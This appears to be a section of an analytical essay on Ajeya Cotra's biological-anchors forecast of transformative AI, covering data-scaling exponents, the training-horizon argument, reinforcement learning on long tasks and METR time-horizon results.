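For language models, later work has mostly supported an α close to 1. Researchers who deliberately introduced errors into the Chinchilla analysis found that some kinds of error make the otherwise constant ratio of tokens to parameters trend up or down, but that the main results hold despite sizeable errors. Scaling laws in general are still hard to check. Of 51 scaling-law papers in another team's survey, only 28 describe their curve-fitting method, and only 19 come with analysis code.

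A transformative model might also need reinforcement learning, where the evidence is much weaker. Hilton and colleagues fitted their results to an equation of the form

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^a + (E_c / E)^b

Here I is performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the amount of experience. The exponents a and b describe how quickly performance improves with N and E respectively. When N and E are chosen to make the best use of a compute budget, the two terms on the right stay in a fixed proportion, so E grows as N^(a/b). The ratio a/b therefore corresponds to Cotra's α.

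The table lists the values of α implied by their measurements and by the two language-model results they cite. The last column shows how each value would change the data needed at 3e14 parameters, compared with α = 0.8, if all the laws gave the same data requirement at GPT-3's size. Procgen is a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels.

| Setting | Growth of best model size with compute | Implied α | Data needed, relative to α = 0.8 |
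|---|---|---|---|
| Language, Kaplan | C^0.73 | 0.37 | 1/25 |
| Language, Hoffmann | C^0.50 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Procgen games | C^0.40 to C^0.65 | 0.54 to 1.5 | 1/7 to 180 |
| Dota 2, one against one | C^0.76 | 0.32 | 1/37 |
| Digit labelling | C^0.66 to C^0.80 | 0.25 to 0.52 | 1/60 to 1/8 |

Hilton and colleagues advise against taking their reinforcement learning results at face value, because they did not run a separate learning-rate schedule for each compute budget, which is close to the flaw that affected Kaplan's results. At face value, the results span about four orders of magnitude, more than a whole horizon range. They raise the possibility that careful measurement would give C^0.5, and so an α of 1, in every domain, but consider their evidence inconclusive.

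The constant in the data scaling law is less settled than the exponent. Developers often train models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio implies, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In experiments with such models, the scaling exponent stays about the same but the constant in front of it changes. In Cotra's formula, this practice would raise K and therefore the estimated compute needed to train a transformative model, even though developers do it to make capable models cheaper to use.

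For mixture-of-experts models, the data requirement also depends on whether we count total or active parameters. Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring model size by the FLOP in a forward pass when networks differ greatly in FLOP per parameter. In their Procgen experiments, the scaling laws for widening and deepening a network seemed different when they measured size in parameters, but much more similar when they measured it in FLOP. If this holds for mixture-of-experts models, the active parameter count is the better measure of size. For a brain-scale model with the proportions of Kimi K3, using the active count reduces the data requirement by a factor of about 13.

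## Whether a transformative task needs long-horizon training

Cotra's reason for taking the long range of H seriously is an argument about how a model could learn to learn.

### The argument from meta-learning

Cotra saw two ways for a single model to make the world economy grow ten times faster. It could take over a large share of all jobs, or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering so fast that the resulting technologies raised growth. Either way, it would keep encountering things its training had not covered and would have to learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

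Developers might avoid this requirement by teaching the skills in advance. Cotra thought short-horizon models could automate over 5% of the valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient, including customer service, routine coding and factory jobs such as tying knots. People still dispute how far this can go. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that companies build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't.

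Cotra next argued that models learn far too slowly through ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, makes a small correction to the parameters after each batch of data. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's Dota bot for 7,000. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 subjective years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. SGD applies the same rule to every data point, while people can reason about what an experience means. SGD's efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades, and Cotra doubted that researchers would design by hand an algorithm that could learn as efficiently as people.

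But these figures compare a network trained from scratch with a person whose brain has already been shaped by evolution. They also include the training for everything the network learns. After training on 3,000 years' worth of reading, a network may need very little extra training to learn one more skill.

If researchers can't write an efficient learning algorithm, they can still train a model to become an efficient learner, which is called meta-learning. SGD slowly searches for a model that learns faster than SGD does. The direct method is to train the model on many tasks that each require it to master an unfamiliar skill and then use it. Each task is one data point and lasts as long as the learning takes.

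Efficient learning may also come as a by-product of short-horizon training. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, although it was trained only to predict the next token. Cotra gave little weight to this because such tasks would take a person less than a minute, and the person would mostly know how to do them already.

The last step estimates how long the meta-learning tasks would have to be. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and Cotra infers that hundreds of millions of generations of natural selection improved animals' ability to learn. Each generation lasted months or years, so each comparison between one brain and a slightly different one took roughly that long. Cotra therefore takes months or years as the "naive" default for H. She bases only the length of each trial on evolution and doesn't assume that training repeats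 all of evolution's computation.

The step from generation length to a long training horizon is the weakest. Generation length reflects how natural selection gets its feedback, through survival and offspring, but a developer can test a model's learning ability much sooner. As Cotra notes, people plan well beyond one generation, so evolution produced abilities that work over longer periods than its own feedback loop. The human genome also holds only about 750 megabytes, which may mean there is relatively little to learn over the longest horizons.

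Cotra sketched what long-horizon training might look like. Many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person graded the result. The model would have to run at thousands of forward passes a second, or training would take too long in real time.

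### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra listed several ways to avoid long-horizon training. A developer can train a model to imitate experts, or have people reward actions that they expect to turn out well. Adults do something similar when they praise children for brushing their teeth, long before the benefits appear. If judging an action is easier to learn than performing it, the developer can also train a small reward model on a small number of human ratings, then use it to grade the large model as often as necessary.

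Another method is to build long decisions out of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can explain the decision as a chain of simple judgements about the offer, the company's value and its prospects. A model could learn to make each judgement, chain many together, and then train on the conclusion to reach it faster next time. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved in essentially this way, by searching through many possible moves and learning from the result.

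Some skills learned on short problems also work on long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on sums of increasing length would eventually handle sums of any length, because applying the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to get them all right. Other long-horizon behaviours may be simple enough to learn from a few long examples, which keeps the average horizon short. In some tasks, the model acts only briefly and the consequences play out over a long time without it. The developer then pays mainly to run the simulation, which usually costs less than running the model.

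Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. On this view, the model learns concepts from prediction that transfer to almost any task, so it needs only a small amount of further training to learn a particular one. H would then be close to its value for language modelling, whatever task the model was later trained on.

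Cotra gave the short range a probability of 20%, the medium range 30% and the long range 15%. She gave the medium range the highest probability because she thought the methods above would probably shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, while reaching the short range would require shortening it by five or six. She expected developers to need years of practice with these methods, so she considered a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

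The long-horizon argument affects more of the forecast than the 15% weight on the long-horizon anchor, because the genome and evolution anchors, weighted at 10% each, also assume that a transformative model needs some ability that evolution selected for.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved towards shorter horizons, mainly because she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. A model that automated most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce models that could automate the rest of science. Such a model could do tasks close to those it had practised in training and would not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently.

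Coding is also well suited to short-horizon training. A lot of code is available online, companies can record how their engineers work, and existing models can generate more examples. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, while much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is left out of the published paper.

Cotra now put significant weight on the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. That means a horizon of about one subjective second and about 30 times less compute than the middle of the short-horizon range. The model could still go through reinforcement learning, as long as this needed far less data than the training on text.

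Cotra had seen little evidence of models learning skills that take people a long time, so she had not concluded that meta-learning took little compute. A language model that translates a sentence after seeing two examples already knows both languages, and a bilingual person would understand the task at once. Some people cited EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as proof that SGD could match human efficiency. Cotra replied that those hours went into learning how each game worked, which a person understands in 15 to 60 seconds. More convincing evidence would be a model that trained on several games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

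The revision therefore depends on whether automated AI research would speed up progress as much as Cotra expected. If progress is limited mainly by computing power for experiments, many automated researchers will help much less.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Since 2024, developers have trained language models heavily on problems with checkable answers. The models write out long chains of reasoning and receive a reward if the result is correct. These chains resemble Cotra's idea of building long decisions out of short steps, but the reward often comes only at the end, which should lengthen the effective horizon.

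An estimate from September 2025 shows how little information these rewards carry. In text training, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. A reward that marks an attempt as right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. On tasks that take people an hour or two, a model might write a million tokens, so the reward would carry at most a millionth of a bit per token. Reinforcement learning therefore gives the model roughly 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than text training for the same amount of computation.

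At four tokens a second, 10,000 tokens is about 42 subjective minutes and a million tokens is nearly three days. Both are in Cotra's medium range. If a model with 1e11 active parameters, about the size of Kimi K3, needed as many 10,000-token attempts as the Chinchilla ratio gives for text tokens, it would make about 2e12 attempts. These would take 4e27 FLOP for the forward passes alone. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a February 2026 essay, quotes a chatbot's summary of an Epoch AI estimate that puts all of GPT-5's training at about 5e25 FLOP, about 80 times less.

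So reinforcement learning has worked with far fewer long examples than the formula would require if every data point were long, probably because text training had already taught the models most of what they needed. According to a guess in the same summary, reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as GPT-5's text training. Even at 200%, the whole run would use only three times as much compute as the text stage, as if H had risen from one token to three.

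The information estimate is limited because partial credit can reveal more than one bit, and one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. Still, the estimate suggests that reinforcement learning may produce strong but narrow skills, with less of the unplanned breadth that came from training on text.

Kim and colleagues' success with shortened tasks supports Cotra's hope that training on short tasks carries over to long ones. They shortened Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation tasks by letting the model bundle several steps into one action and by splitting the goal into subgoals. The models could often handle longer versions without more training. But the rules stayed the same at every length, as in Cotra's arithmetic example. The results may not carry over to running a company for a year, which involves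 problems that don't come up in a day.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, considers why progress hasn't slowed more visibly even though practising longer tasks takes more computation. One possibility is that laboratories waste less computation than they used to. GPT-4's first training run reportedly added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise, and fixing an error like that can help as much as adding a great deal of hardware. Another possibility is that models were failing at long tasks for simple reasons. In one well-known test, models gave up on puzzles that required hundreds of moves, even though they could easily have written a program to solve them. Goedecke suspects that practice on longer tasks mainly taught models to keep going. If so, persistence is one of the simple long-horizon behaviours that Cotra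 thought a model might learn from few examples. Goedecke offers no measurements and doubts that even the laboratories know how much of their computation is useful.

### What models can do now

METR's task time horizons can show whether models need long-horizon training to do long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an engineer five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

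METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can do doubles every 3.6 months.

That rate is a tenfold increase each year. An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found the same rate and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, but so far the rate hasn't fallen.

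The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour result could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

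These results count against the view that a model needs months of experience per data point to do work lasting days. They are weaker evidence about work lasting years, but Cotra now doubts that much of that work is indivisible. Debugging one error is a true one-hour task because each action depends on the last, but a project that takes several years of labour is mostly a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks, which different people can do in parallel. If that were completely true, models that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Cotra expects it to be only partly true, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, and a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may not divide at all.

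Models do worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes the gap to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Of these two problems, only slow feedback lengthens H. METR's staff could judge a proposed evaluation by reading it, so the failures seem to come more from unclear standards than from long horizons.

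Learning on the job is harder to assess. A model can learn from material in its context window without any change to its parameters, and a week-long software task probably requires a good deal of this. But METR's tasks don't distinguish this learning from skills the model already had, and developers still pay for practice environments to teach specific skills. Cotra's test with an unfamiliar video game would measure learning on the job more directly.

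### Comparison with the short anchor

The estimate of 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5 is 200,000 times lower than the short anchor's median of 1e31, but the anchor assumes 2020 algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, they improved about 240-fold in the five years to GPT-5, which lowers the anchor to 4e28 FLOP and the gap to about 800-fold. At Cotra's original rate for this anchor, which halves the compute required every three years, the gap would still be about 60,000-fold.

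The conversion is rough. The improvement rate comes from models of the sizes developers train today, and nobody has tested whether it applies to a model with 3e14 parameters. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while it reasons about a problem. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* attributes much of the recent progress to this reasoning computation, and notes that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before it.

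Current models can therefore do day-long and week-long tasks with much less training than even the short anchor allows. This does not refute the anchor, because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, and the world economy isn't growing ten times faster. AI progress is also still some way short of the lower bar of 2022, which requires AI research to speed up many times over. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

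In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that the short anchor is ruled out because models have already moved past tasks that take people seconds. This confuses METR's task time horizon with effective horizon length. Models that learned mostly from next-token prediction can now do long tasks, which is evidence for the short anchor.

Alexander also argues that the choice of horizon matters little, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave an average near the medium one. The February reply objects that extreme estimates don't become trustworthy by cancelling. It compares them to an economist's growth forecast that includes a 10% chance of the return of Christ and a 10% chance of the arrival of generous aliens. The objection is sound on this point, because cancellation keeps the average near the medium anchor but gives no reason to think that anchor is right.

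Alexander's argument about dates is stronger. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would take over five years to cover the thousandfold difference between one horizon range and the next. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander reports, it takes about three years.
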